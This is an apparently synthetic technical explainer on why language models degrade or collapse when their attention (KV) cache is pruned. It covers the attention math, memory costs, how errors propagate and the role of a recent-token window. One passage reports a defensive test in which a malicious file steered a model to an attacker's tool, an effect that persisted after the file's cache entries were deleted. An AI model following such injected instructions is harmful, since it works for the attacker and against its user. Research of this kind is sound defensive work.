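# Why language models fail when their attention cache is pruned: gaps in the context, growing errors and the recent tokens that prevent collapse

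## The attention cache and what pruning removes

A large language model stores pairs of vectors (lists of numbers), a key and a value, for all the text it has read, and uses them to compute new output. On long texts, this store, called the attention cache or KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. To save memory, many systems permanently delete part of the cache, which is called pruning or eviction. This leaves gaps in the context, the text the model can draw on. Pruning often reduces quality only slightly, but in some settings the output breaks down abruptly, and the literature contains several competing explanations.

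Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, and every layer replaces that vector with an updated one, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The cache works because a token's hidden states depend on the tokens before it and never on those after.

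### Queries, keys, values and softmax

Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has a number of attention heads, which carry out the same calculation side by side with different learned parameters. In each head, three learned matrices turn a token's hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the newest token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, its own included. A high product marks an earlier token as relevant. The head divides these scores by the square root of the key's length, which keeps them in a moderate range, and passes them through softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With q for the newest token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and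 value of token i, and d for the length of a key:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax denominator and the weighted sum of values both include every token in the cache, so when a system deletes an entry, the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The layer then joins the outputs of its heads and passes the result through a small network to produce the hidden state for the next layer.

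The key and value of token 500 depend only on tokens 1 to 500, so they stay the same when token 501 arrives. The model can therefore store them instead of recomputing them from the raw text at each step, though the formula allows either. As Kim and Park (2026) explain in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, a model with a cache computes a query, key and value for the new token alone and reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. To write 1,000 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt, a model without a cache would process about 1.5 million tokens, counting repeats, while a model with a cache processes about 2,000. An unpruned cache doesn't change the output, because the stored vectors are the same ones the model would have recomputed.

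A model runs in two stages. In prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and fills the cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the whole cache at each step and adding one token to it.

### What the cache costs

For every token, the cache stores a key vector and a value vector in each key-value head of each layer, and each number normally takes 2 bytes. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a version that accepts 128K tokens, has 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of 3,072 numbers, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). Its heads together store 3,072 key numbers and 3,072 value numbers per layer for each token. One token thus takes 32 × 6,144 × 2 = 393,216 bytes, and 128K tokens (131,072) take 48 GB, counting 2³⁰ bytes to the gigabyte. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give the same figure in *LOCRET*, a paper on pruning for consumer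 hardware, and note that a cache of this size does not fit on the 24 GB graphics card they used.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a larger model with a smaller cache. It has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so groups of four query heads consult the same keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names a smaller cache as one reason for this design, known as grouped-query attention. With 8 heads of 128 numbers each, a token takes 131,072 bytes, a third of the figure for Phi-3-mini. The same formula covers other models:

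| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Key-value heads × numbers per head | Bytes per token | Cache at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 32 × 96 | 393,216 | 48 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 × 128 | 131,072 | 16 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 8 × 128 | 327,680 | 40 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 4 × 256 | 65,536 | 8 GB |

The dimensions in the last row come from *Minima-KV* (2026). Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid model. Three quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent summary of fixed size, and the remaining quarter keep a key and value for every token. Designs like this shrink the cache by a constant factor, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

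Contexts have grown faster than such savings. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that a million tokens of context would take 328 GB for Llama-3-70B, more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors can hold, and Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, report that the leading models now accept more than a million tokens. Long before that point, the cache limits how many users one processor can serve. In Yao and colleagues' example, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model leave about 16 GB free on a single H100, enough for about 50 simultaneous requests of 2,000 tokens each but only one of 100,000. Decoding also slows as the cache grows, because every step reads the entire cache from memory. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a step takes about 5 milliseconds at 5,000 tokens and 25 at 500,000.

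Agents increase the demand for cache memory. An agent alternates between calling the model and using tools such as a web search or a command line, and each round adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and the tool's output to the context. *AgentKV* (2026) reports that agent workloads consume up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Memory use depends more directly on the peak length of the context, which *Lachesis* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds is 29 times that of chat. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on one server processor running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the weights leave about 32 GB for caching. One agent with a 50,000-token context takes 4.6 GB of that, so about six agents fit, while twenty working at once need 127 GB. At any moment, much of this memory is idle while agents wait for tools to finish, but each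 agent will need nearly all of its share again on its next call.

### Deleting entries, shrinking them or moving them

Pruning is one of several ways to reduce the cache's memory use, and the others fail in different ways. Quantization, for instance, stores each number at lower precision, such as in 2 bits instead of the standard 16. *Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) notes that this reduces the precision of the cache but not the number of entries, so every earlier token is still there in slightly distorted form. At 2 bits, the 48 GB cache of Phi-3-mini shrinks to 6 GB, though in tests by Huang and colleagues the conversion needed so much working memory that the 24 GB card still ran out. Quantization can also shrink the cache only so far, because each number needs at least one bit, while the context can keep growing.

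Offloading moves the cache to slower memory, such as a computer's main memory or a solid-state drive, and fetches it back when the model needs it. This keeps the contents intact but adds delay. Jaiswal and colleagues found that loading a 5 GB context from a solid-state drive takes 1 to 2.5 seconds under average load, and that up to 76 percent of requests in their baseline system had to wait for such a transfer before the model produced a first token. Related methods keep the full cache in fast memory and read only the relevant part at each step. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *KVpop*, distinguish these methods from eviction because the whole history stays in storage, so memory use has no upper limit.

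Pruning limits the cache's size by permanently deleting entries. Once a key and value are deleted, no later query can use them, however relevant they turn out to be. Singh therefore expects that when the answer may depend on any earlier position, quality drops discontinuously once a system keeps too little of the prompt. Pruning can also be combined with storing entries at lower precision. Keeping half the entries at 2 bits instead of 16 leaves a sixteenth of the original bytes, but the damage from lost entries and reduced precision then occurs together.

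Pruning deletes entries from the attention cache. Huang and colleagues define the smallest entry as the key and value of one token in one attention head of one layer. By that count, each token has 1,024 entries in Phi-3-mini and 256 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each head can keep different tokens, so the gaps in the context can differ between heads. A pruning method usually ranks entries by an importance score, which estimates how useful they will be for processing later tokens, and keeps those with the highest scores.

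The budget is the maximum number of entries the cache may hold. Papers define it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Hauzenberger and colleagues set a number of tokens for each head, which includes a few initial tokens, a recent window and the highest-scoring of the remaining tokens. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, sets one cap across all heads and layers. A fixed budget also keeps a smaller share of a longer prompt. A budget of 256 tokens is 13 percent of the 1,920-token prompts that Garcia used, but 0.2 percent of a 128K prompt.

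### Three moments for pruning

A system can prune between blocks of the prompt, once after the prompt, or repeatedly while the model writes. The timing determines how much memory the system saves and which tokens the model computes with earlier tokens missing from the cache.

In chunked prefill, the system splits a long prompt into blocks and processes them in turn. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as increasingly standard and mention that SGLang, a widely used serving program, uses blocks of 8,192 tokens by default. If the system prunes after each block, the full cache never exists. With a budget of 8,192 tokens per head and blocks of the same size, the cache peaks at 16,384 tokens, an eighth of a 128K prompt. Huang and colleagues work in this setting, which is the most demanding one because the system has to delete entries before it has seen the rest of the prompt, which may include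 the question, and the model must read every later block with parts of the earlier text missing.

Pruning once after prefill avoids that difficulty. The model reads the entire prompt with the full cache, so the hidden states of all prompt tokens are exact, and gaps can affect only the tokens it generates. The system can also use the end of the prompt to judge which entries matter. SnapKV, one of the best-known methods of this type, scores earlier tokens by the attention they receive from a window of queries near the end. In *DeferKV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that even this is slightly too early to delete entries permanently. They delay pruning by one decoding step, because the first query of the answer predicts later attention better than the last query of the prompt does. The drawback of pruning after prefill is peak memory, since the system must hold the full 48 GB before it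 can delete any of it, and memory use falls only when the answer begins. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), for instance, each query attends to only a selection of entries during prefill, yet the full cache stays in memory until the prompt ends.

Pruning during decoding keeps the cache within its budget as the answer grows. It matters most for models that write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, because pruning only once, after the prompt, would let new entries accumulate. Methods differ in how often they prune. Garcia reduces the cache after prefill and again every eight decoding steps. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* uses a more gradual schedule, in which each head replaces at most one entry per step. Pruning during decoding can remove the model's own recent output as well as parts of the prompt.

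### How researchers measure the damage

The usual baseline is the same model with a full cache. A pruned model may score badly on a task simply because the unpruned model is also weak at it, so the difference from that baseline is more informative than the score alone. For example, Garcia lists baselines for five models, which score between 0.179 and 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1 with no pruning during decoding, partly because he caps prompts at 1,920 tokens and answers at 128.

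Pruning can lower a model's performance gradually or abruptly. On LongBench, a collection of sixteen long-text tasks, Kim and Park report an average score of 45.35 for Llama-3.1-8B with its full cache. The average falls to 43.69 when SnapKV deletes half the entries and to 33.23 when it deletes 90 percent. This loss is gradual, whereas collapse is an abrupt fall to scores close to zero, with answers that repeat a phrase endlessly or contain nothing relevant.

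Perplexity, one of the three main measures researchers use, records how well a model predicts an existing text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Because the text is fixed in advance, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a good perplexity doesn't show how the model will behave when it writes freely.

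In a retrieval test, the model must repeat a short fact hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In one version, R.PassKey, the fact is a five-digit number and the text runs to about 100,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues consider the task easy for people and count any accuracy below 95 percent as failure. A single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but a system may still pass with most of the context gone if it happens to keep the few cache entries for the number.

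Question-answering F1 compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Treaty of Ghent" and the model writes "Treaty of Ghent in 1814", precision is 3/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. When a question has several acceptable answers, Garcia follows the usual practice and scores the model's answer against the best match. Because F1 gives partial credit, an answer can get most of the credit even if the one word that matters is wrong.

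## What a missing entry does to later computation

Researchers disagree about why pruned models collapse, but they agree on how missing entries affect an attention head. A short formula gives the exact change in the head's output. The changed output feeds into everything the model computes for the same token in higher layers, including the token's cache entries, which later tokens read.

### The error in one attention head

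When a system deletes an entry, the attention weights on the remaining entries grow to make up for it. The pruning paper *PeekKV* (2026) proves that if the deleted entry had weight a, all the others grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The remaining entries therefore divide up the deleted entry's share in proportion to their existing weights, whether or not they hold anything related to it.

To cover many deletions at once, Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, split the entries into a kept set R and an evicted set E. Let w_E be the total weight that the evicted entries would receive from the current query in a full cache. Let f_R be the head's output from the kept entries alone, with their weights rescaled to sum to one, and f_E the output from the evicted entries alone, rescaled in the same way. The full output f is a weighted average of the two:

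f = (1 − w_E) f_R + w_E f_E

A pruned head returns f_R, so its error is

f_R − f = w_E (f_R − f_E)

*When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) starts from the same identity, in which the error is the product of how much attention the evicted entries would have received and how far their combined content differs from that of the kept entries. The identity holds however the pruning method chose its deletions, as long as the query and the kept entries are themselves correct.

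In a small example with single numbers in place of value vectors, four entries have weights of 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 and values of 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the full output is 0.90.

| Deleted entry | Weight | Value | Output after deletion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.90 | 0 |
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 3.0 | +2.1 |
| One middle entry | 0.05 | 1 | about 0.895 | about −0.005 |
| Last | 0.20 | 4 | 0.125 | −0.775 |

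Deleting the first entry does the most damage, even though its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the output. It held 70 percent of the attention, and without it the other three weights more than triple. Many models have an entry like this at the start of the text, called an attention sink, which is a token that receives much attention although its content matters little. The last entry supplied 0.80 of the 0.90, and if it is deleted, the other entries hold nothing that could replace it. Deleting the middle entry changes the result by less than 1 percent, because its weight is low and its value is close to the output. Pruning works as well as it does because many entries are like the middle one for most queries.

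The errors of separate deletions don't simply add up. Deleting both the first and the last entry removes 90 percent of the attention, but the output becomes 1.0, only 0.1 too high, because the two errors nearly cancel. That cancellation depends on this query's weights. A query that put most of its attention on the last entry would need that entry's value of 4, but the pruned head could only return 1.

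For a single deletion, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, rewrite the error in terms of the deleted entry's own weight a and value v. With the sign convention used here, it is

f_R − f = (a / (1 − a)) (f − v)

The first factor, w/(1 − w) for an entry with attention weight w, is about 0.05 for a weight of 0.05, 0.25 for a weight of 0.20 and 2.3 for a weight of 0.70, so damage rises faster than the weight. The second factor, the difference between the entry's value and the output, also matters. When it is zero, deleting the entry has no effect even if the entry receives most of the attention, so attention weight alone is an incomplete measure of importance. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) covers the opposite extreme, in which a query spreads its attention evenly over n entries. Deleting one then moves the output by 1/(n − 1) of the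 distance between that entry's value and the average value, or about a thousandth of that distance for 1,000 entries.

Bilal and colleagues built an importance score from their formula, but it improved the results only slightly in their tests. Estimating which queries the model would produce while answering helped much more. The formula gives the damage for one known query, but a pruning method has to choose what to delete before most of the relevant queries exist, and the same deletion can be harmless for one query and serious for the next. Kang and Yoo measured this variation in Llama-3.1-8B, using SnapKV to keep 128 tokens per head. On average, the model's real queries during the answer would have placed 16.7 percent of their attention on the evicted entries. The median was 9.4 percent, and in the worst tenth of cases the share was 43 percent or more.

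### Repairing the output after deletion

Li, Li and Lan argue that the share of attention lost to eviction matters less than the difference in content between the kept and evicted entries. They measured both in Llama-3-8B on contexts of 4,096 tokens, with 128 entries per head chosen by H2O, a method that keeps the entries that have accumulated the most attention. The evicted share averaged less than 0.08 and was below 0.05 in most layers. But f_R and f_E were nearly perpendicular throughout the network, and the heads' outputs differed from the full-cache outputs by more than 20 percent on average and by over 60 percent in the lowest layers. They add that keeping only the entries that match recent queries lowers the evicted share but leaves the kept and evicted entries with less in common.

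If f_R and f_E are perpendicular and equally long, an evicted share of 0.08 gives an error of about 12 percent. The rest of the 20 percent error has to come from evicted outputs that are longer than the kept ones, or from layers where the evicted share is far above average. In the second case, the amount of lost attention would still explain a good part of the damage.

Their method, MomentKV, keeps a small summary of what it deletes. For each head it stores the number of deleted entries, the sums of their keys and of their values, and a matrix that records how keys and values vary together. When a new query arrives, the head estimates the missing output as

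f_E ≈ v̄ + S q / (n √d)

Here v̄ is the average of the n deleted values, q is the query, d is the length of a key, and S is the matrix after adjustment for the averages. The first term is the same for every query. The second shifts the estimate towards the deleted values whose keys fit the current query. The head also estimates the evicted share from the query's score against the average deleted key, and uses that share to mix the formula's estimate with f_R. The approximation is accurate when the deleted entries would all have received similar scores. MomentKV therefore preferentially deletes entries that its summary already predicts well.

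MomentKV averaged 46.38 on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B's cache pruned to 128 entries per head after a full prefill. SnapKV averaged 43.21 and the full cache 49.29, so MomentKV recovered about half of the points SnapKV lost. Most of the gain came from correcting the output, which added 2.41 points on its own, while changing which entries were kept added 0.57 on its own. Ada-KV, the strongest competing method, divides the budget unevenly among heads and reached 45.03. At 1,024 entries, MomentKV's lead over Ada-KV shrank from 1.35 points to 0.59, as the formula predicts when a smaller share of entries is evicted.

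The summary also takes memory. A key in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 numbers, so the summary needs 128² + 2 × 128 = 16,640 numbers per head, as many as 65 cache entries. The paper reports this as 6.4 percent of the retained cache, which is correct for a budget of 1,024 entries, but at 128 entries it is about half. Ada-KV with 256 entries scored 46.79, slightly more than MomentKV with 128 entries and its summary. Interpolating between Ada-KV's two scores suggests that MomentKV leads by about half a point at equal memory.

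Other repairs have done worse. Kang and Yoo tested four, modelled on published methods: merging deleted entries into one substitute entry, merging them into several, adding deleted values to kept ones, and adjusting the scores of the kept tokens. Each came 8 to 57 percent closer to its own attention-level target, but they changed the LongBench average by only −0.48 to +0.02 points compared with SnapKV. None of the four stores the matrix of keys and values that MomentKV relies on, so these results don't directly contradict MomentKV's. Li, Li and Lan also found that adding back only the average deleted value gained less than one point. Restoring the lost amount of attention seems to do little unless the repair also supplies the content that the particular query would have found.

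### From a wrong output to the next cache entry

The formula covers one head and one query, but a missing entry also affects the rest of the model. When the model processes a new token, say number 501, after part of the earlier text has been deleted from the cache, it starts from the token's embedding, a fixed vector for each item in its vocabulary. The first layer computes a query, a key and a value from this embedding, so token 501's first-layer cache entry is correct whatever the system has deleted.

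The error begins in the first layer, where each attention head returns f_R instead of f. The layer combines the heads' outputs by multiplying them by a learned matrix. This can enlarge or shrink a head's error, so Bilal and colleagues measure the error after this step. The layer's hidden state then differs from the one a full cache would have given.

The second layer multiplies this hidden state by its own learned matrices, so the error enters all three vectors, with different consequences:

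- **The query** now gives different scores to every cached key, so the head can misread entries that are still intact.
- **The key** determines which later tokens will attend to token 501, so some may overlook it and others may give it too much weight.
- **The value** is what those later tokens receive from it.

The second layer has its own missing entries, and their effect combines with the error from the first layer. The same happens in each further layer, so an entry near the top of the model is affected by gaps in all the layers below. Each layer stores token 501's key and value in the cache, and token 502 attends to them. Token 502 is therefore affected by both the original gap and the distorted entries of token 501. If the errors change the final probabilities enough, the model picks a different token, and from then on the text differs from what the full cache would have produced.

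Huang and colleagues express this in a compact notation. Let c_k be the correct cache entry of token k, and F the computation that produces it. With a full cache,

c_k = F(c₁, c₂, …, c_{k−1})

With a budget of b entries, the model can only compute an approximation, marked by a tilde:

c̃_k = F(c̃_{p₁}, c̃_{p₂}, …, c̃_{p_{b′}}), where b′ ≤ b

The positions p₁ to p_{b′} are those still in the cache. The inputs have tildes, like the output, because the model computes each approximate entry from earlier approximate entries. Huang and colleagues consider a pruning method good if it keeps the difference between c̃_k and c_k small. In their experiments, the errors in hidden states were large when the system kept few or none of the most recent tokens. Errors can build up from one entry to the next, but they don't have to, because a distorted entry has little effect if later queries give it little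 weight. Measurements are needed to tell whether errors keep growing.

Entries closer to the correct ones are also not always more useful. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) examines systems that reuse entries for passages cached in other contexts, which are wrong because they were computed without the text that now precedes them. The researchers repaired one passage either by inserting the exact entries that a full prefill would have produced or by recomputing the passage against the imperfect cache. Recomputing gave better answers in all seven settings, by 0.13 to 0.38 on the paper's measure, although the recomputed entries still differed from the exact ones by a median of 23 to 30 percent. Exact entries helped more than twice as much when the researchers also restored the exact entries of the earlier passages. Entries apparently work best with the cache from which the model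 computed them. The study concerns reuse, but a pruned cache similarly mixes entries computed before a deletion with entries computed after it.

### Why the moment of pruning matters

When a system prunes after a complete prefill, the model has already computed the entries of later tokens with the deleted text in view, so those entries can retain some of its content. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) tested this by changing one field in a prompt that a model had already processed. Updating only the field's own entries had almost no effect on the model's decision. The decision changed as the researchers also updated the entries of later tokens, and the effect levelled off only once they had replaced many of them. The entries at some of these tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks, already held a conclusion computed from the field. A simple classifier could read that conclusion,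 although the paper notes that this alone would not show that the model uses it.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a method for removing a span, such as an outdated search result or a malicious instruction, so that the model behaves as if it had never read it. Deleting the span's cache entries stops later tokens from attending to it directly, but it can still influence them through the entries of tokens that came after it and were processed with it in view. Exact removal therefore requires recomputing everything after the span. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes the same obstacle for any system that needs to withdraw a passage.

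In one test, a file with malicious instructions had steered Qwen3-8B to the wrong tool in 100 cases. After the researchers deleted the file's cache entries and renumbered the later positions, the model still chose a wrong tool in 72 of those cases, including 53 where it picked the attacker's tool. In another test, on 822 questions with a misleading passage, the model gave 329 wrong answers after the deletion, and just over half of these relied on the deleted passage.

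A third test produced a more extreme score but weaker evidence that deleted text leaves lasting traces. Two sentences gave different numbers for the same keyword, and the researchers deleted the first. Llama-3.1-8B then answered with exactly the remaining number in at most 3 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent after a full recomputation. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers in the same test often contained the right number along with extra numbers that appeared in neither sentence. This looks more like general disruption than a lasting trace of the deleted sentence, and the renumbering of positions may have contributed to it.

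KVEraser uses a small trained add-on to the model to fill the gap left by a deleted span with replacement entries. These counteract the traces that the span left in later entries, and the rest of the cache stays unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, this restored the score on the number test to 100 percent at every length up to 32K tokens. On three question-answering sets, KVEraser scored 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for plain deletion.

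Pruning to save memory aims to reproduce the answer that the full cache would have given, so traces of the deleted text in the remaining entries are useful. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model writes a short summary after each block of reasoning, and the system then deletes the block and keeps the summary's entries. The paper compares these entries with new ones computed from the same summary text without the block. It reports that the original entries carry reasoning capacity beyond the words of the summary, and calls keeping them critical. Such traces are incomplete, though. In an example from *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), an early record gives a deadline of 12 hours and a later one changes it to 18. Hiding the first record removes the outdated number, but also the unit, which the current answer still needs.

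Traces in the prompt do not protect the answer, because the model computes most of the answer's tokens after pruning. Kang and Yoo let the model produce two answer tokens before pruning, which takes one decoding step beyond prefill. Across five models and three budgets, the LongBench average rose from 35.3 with SnapKV to 44.2, compared with 44.3 for the full cache. The gain was the same when they kept SnapKV's scores and changed only the timing. They hypothesize that the first answer tokens, chosen with the full cache, guide the rest of the answer. The mechanism described above would add to this effect, since the first answer token's entries also enter the cache without error.

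Pruning does more harm during chunked prefill, because the gaps then make the prompt's own entries approximate. Smaller blocks expose more of the prompt to this error. In a 128K prompt, three quarters of the tokens come after the first pruning step with blocks of 32K tokens, and fifteen sixteenths with blocks of 8K. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the smaller blocks tended to lower scores, by up to 20 percent for two methods that restrict some heads to the first and most recent tokens.

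Park and colleagues point out that pruning after prefill, between blocks and during decoding are the same procedure with different block sizes. A block as long as the prompt gives a single pruning step after prefill, and a block of one token gives pruning at every decoding step. They prune after every 128 tokens and call this strictly harder than pruning after prefill, but their reasons concern only the choice of entries. Gaps in the cache also cause errors while the model reads, and a plain comparison of early and late pruning doesn't separate these errors from the damage caused by choosing entries poorly.

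*Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much of the loss from early pruning comes from gaps in the context and how much from choosing entries without knowing the question. The study tested a model that fills in several tokens at a time, on 200 questions that each require facts from more than one passage. Pruning after the full prompt gave an F1 of 38.41 on a scale of 0 to 100, and pruning between blocks of 512 tokens gave 26.90. A third version also pruned early but used the question to rank the entries. It scored 37.16 and used less cache memory than the version that pruned between blocks. Most of the loss in this test thus came from choosing entries without knowing the question, and reading with gaps seems to have lowered the score only a little.

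## Explanation one: the model loses the text just before the gap

A pruned model may fail because the system has deleted text that the model has just read. The next token often completes a word, number or clause that began a few tokens earlier, so queries tend to put much of their attention on recent entries. Deleting them can therefore distort almost every token that follows, while deleting an old entry usually harms only the few queries that need it.

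To prevent this, a system can keep the most recent tokens, called the recent window, whatever their importance scores. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), most systems keep a small recent window, along with a few initial tokens and some tokens that attract much attention. The most direct evidence that a model needs this window comes from Locret, the pruning method of Huang and colleagues, who call the window's tokens stabilizers.

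### How Locret chooses what to keep

Because Locret prunes during chunked prefill, it has to score tokens without knowing what comes later. For this, Huang and colleagues add a small trained network, called a retaining head, to each layer. It takes a token's query, key and value vectors in that layer, joined end to end, and returns one importance score for each key-value head:

s = σ([q, k, v] W₁) W₂

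W₁ and W₂ are the matrices that training adjusts, and σ is a nonlinear function. The score depends only on the token and the text before it, so the system computes it once and stores it with the entry.

The training data are prompts with known answers. For each prompt token, the target score is the highest dot product between its key and the query of any answer token, so a token counts as important if at least one answer token attends to it strongly. The training also penalises large differences between neighbouring scores, since important passages usually span several tokens. The original model stays frozen. Training on 3,000 examples of up to 10,240 tokens took less than an hour on one processor.

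With a budget of b entries per head and a window of n_s tokens, the system then handles a prompt as follows:

1. It sets aside the last 100 tokens of the prompt and splits the rest into blocks.
2. The model reads a block, attending to the entries still in the cache, and the retaining heads score the new entries.
3. The system adds the new entries to the cache. Unless this is the final block, it gives the last n_s tokens an infinite score in every head.
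4. In each head, it keeps the b entries with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
5. After the final block, the model reads the 100 tokens set aside and begins its answer.

The system keeps the recent window by giving its tokens infinite scores. It presumably restores their original scores when the next block arrives, because Huang and colleagues define the window as the last tokens of the current block. The published pseudocode omits this step. Without it, the system would keep every old window permanently, and three windows of 2,500 tokens would already exceed a budget of 6,000. The system also renumbers the positions of the kept entries consecutively.

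One typical setting has a budget of 6,000 entries per head, blocks of 4,096 tokens and a window of 2,500 tokens. The cache therefore peaks at about 10,100 entries per head, and the window takes up 42 percent of the budget. Near the end of a 128K prompt, the remaining 3,500 entries can hold only about one in 37 of the older tokens.

Locret performs well despite this compression. On nine tasks from ∞Bench, which includes the number-finding test R.PassKey, it averaged 34.73 with Phi-3-mini, compared with 38.18 for the full cache. With Llama-3.1-8B the averages were 43.48 and 43.81. Huang and colleagues also hid numbers in 50 prompts averaging ten million tokens, and Locret found every one with a budget of 6,000. At 10,240 tokens per block, the system pruned about a thousand times per prompt. Errors evidently did not build up enough to cause a failure, although a number is easy to spot in irrelevant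 filler text.

### What happened when the window shrank

To test whether the window is necessary, Huang and colleagues varied its length, n_s, on 20 items from R.Number, a similar hidden-number task from ∞Bench, using Phi-3-mini. Accuracy dropped sharply as they shortened the window, and with no window the model failed completely. On the whole task, with its usual window, Locret scores 97.46, slightly above the full cache's 97.12. Each of the 20 items is worth five percentage points, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but the fall from near-perfect accuracy to complete failure is too large to be due to chance.

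The researchers also measured how far pruned runs deviated from a run with no pruning. They tracked the largest deviation in any component of the prompt's last hidden state across the model's layers, and measured the average deviation of the predicted importance scores. Both deviations were large when the window was short or absent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap makes the predicted scores unstable, so the system deletes the wrong entries, which amplifies the errors in the hidden states.

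The chain is plausible, but it has to begin one step earlier, when the gap distorts the vectors used for scoring. A retaining head scores a token from the token's query, key and value, which are distorted from the second layer upwards. The retaining heads in those layers may handle the distorted vectors badly because they were trained on prompts that the model had read in full. Bad scores then cause bad deletions, which further distort the hidden states of the next block. The system never recomputes a score, so a wrong one stays with its entry.

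The two error curves fit this loop, but they don't show how much each part of it contributes. For instance, the same average error in the scores can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which scores change. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the system deletes the same entries as before. But because the ranking compares scores from different blocks directly, even a small rise in only the later blocks' scores can push out everything the model read earlier.

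### Bad scores or missing neighbours

When there is no window, the model reads the start of each block without the text just before it, and the system also ranks entries by scores that have become unreliable. The test doesn't separate these two effects, though the design of Locret gives some hints.

The missing neighbours directly affect only a small part of the text. The system doesn't prune within a block, so the thousandth token of a block can always attend to the 999 tokens before it, and only the first few tokens come right after the gap. Huang and colleagues use blocks of 3,072 tokens for Phi-3-mini. If the hidden number takes up ten tokens, the chance that a block boundary cuts through it is 9 in 3,072, or about 0.3 percent. So in nearly every prompt, the model reads the whole number within one block, along with nearby text.

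The window also doesn't directly help the model answer. According to the pseudocode, the final block gets no infinite scores, and the last 100 tokens are in the cache at every window length. A longer window can therefore improve the answer only by changing how the model read the earlier blocks and which of their entries survived. For these reasons, it seems more likely that the missing neighbours led to bad scores, and that the bad scores caused the complete failure.

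An experiment could settle this by varying the scores and the window separately. Huang and colleagues already had the scores from an unpruned run, since they used them to measure the error. In one test, the system could use these scores to choose which entries to keep, with no window. In a second test, it would rank entries by the scores from the failed run but also keep the last 2,500 tokens outside the budget, so that they take no space from older entries.

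| Source of the scores | Recent window | If bad scores cause the failure | If missing neighbours cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a window | No | Fails | Fails |
| Full-cache run | No | Recovers | Fails |
| Run without a window | Yes, outside the budget | Fails | Recovers |
| Full-cache run | Yes, outside the budget | Works | Works |

A simpler check would be to look in the cache just before the model answers. If the entries for the digits are gone, the system removed the wrong entries. If they are still there and the answer is wrong, the model can't use them, which would point to distorted hidden states.

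### Scores that depend on later text

In chunked prefill, a scoring method also fails if it needs text that the model has not yet read. H2O relies on accumulated attention, but the last tokens of a block have had almost no later tokens to attend to them. SnapKV relies on queries from the end of the prompt, but a block in the middle of a long prompt ends in ordinary text.

Huang and colleagues measured this problem on texts of 6,000 tokens. They picked the most important tenth of the tokens using only the first part of a text, then picked again using all of it, and counted how many tokens appeared in both selections. The selections differed greatly for H2O and SnapKV. Locret's scores don't change when more text arrives, so its selections match by design. Matching selections alone are weak evidence that a method picks the right tokens, though, because a method that always picked the earliest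 tokens would also produce them.

The scores on ∞Bench with Phi-3-mini show what this costs:

| Method | Hidden number (R.Number) | Summary | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 97.12 | 17.92 | 55.46 |
| Locret | 97.46 | 16.82 | 46.29 |
| H2O | 3.39 | 15.35 | 45.41 |
| SnapKV | 2.54 | 15.44 | 41.92 |
| SirLLM | 3.39 | 21.06 | 44.98 |

H2O and SnapKV failed almost completely on the hidden number but came close to Locret on the other two tasks, which don't depend on a few exact tokens. The results for SirLLM, in the last row, show that a recent window doesn't solve the problem by itself. SirLLM keeps the tokens that the model found hard to predict and, like Locret, doesn't need later text. In these tests it also kept the first 4 tokens and the last 1,000, but it scored only 3.39 on the hidden number.

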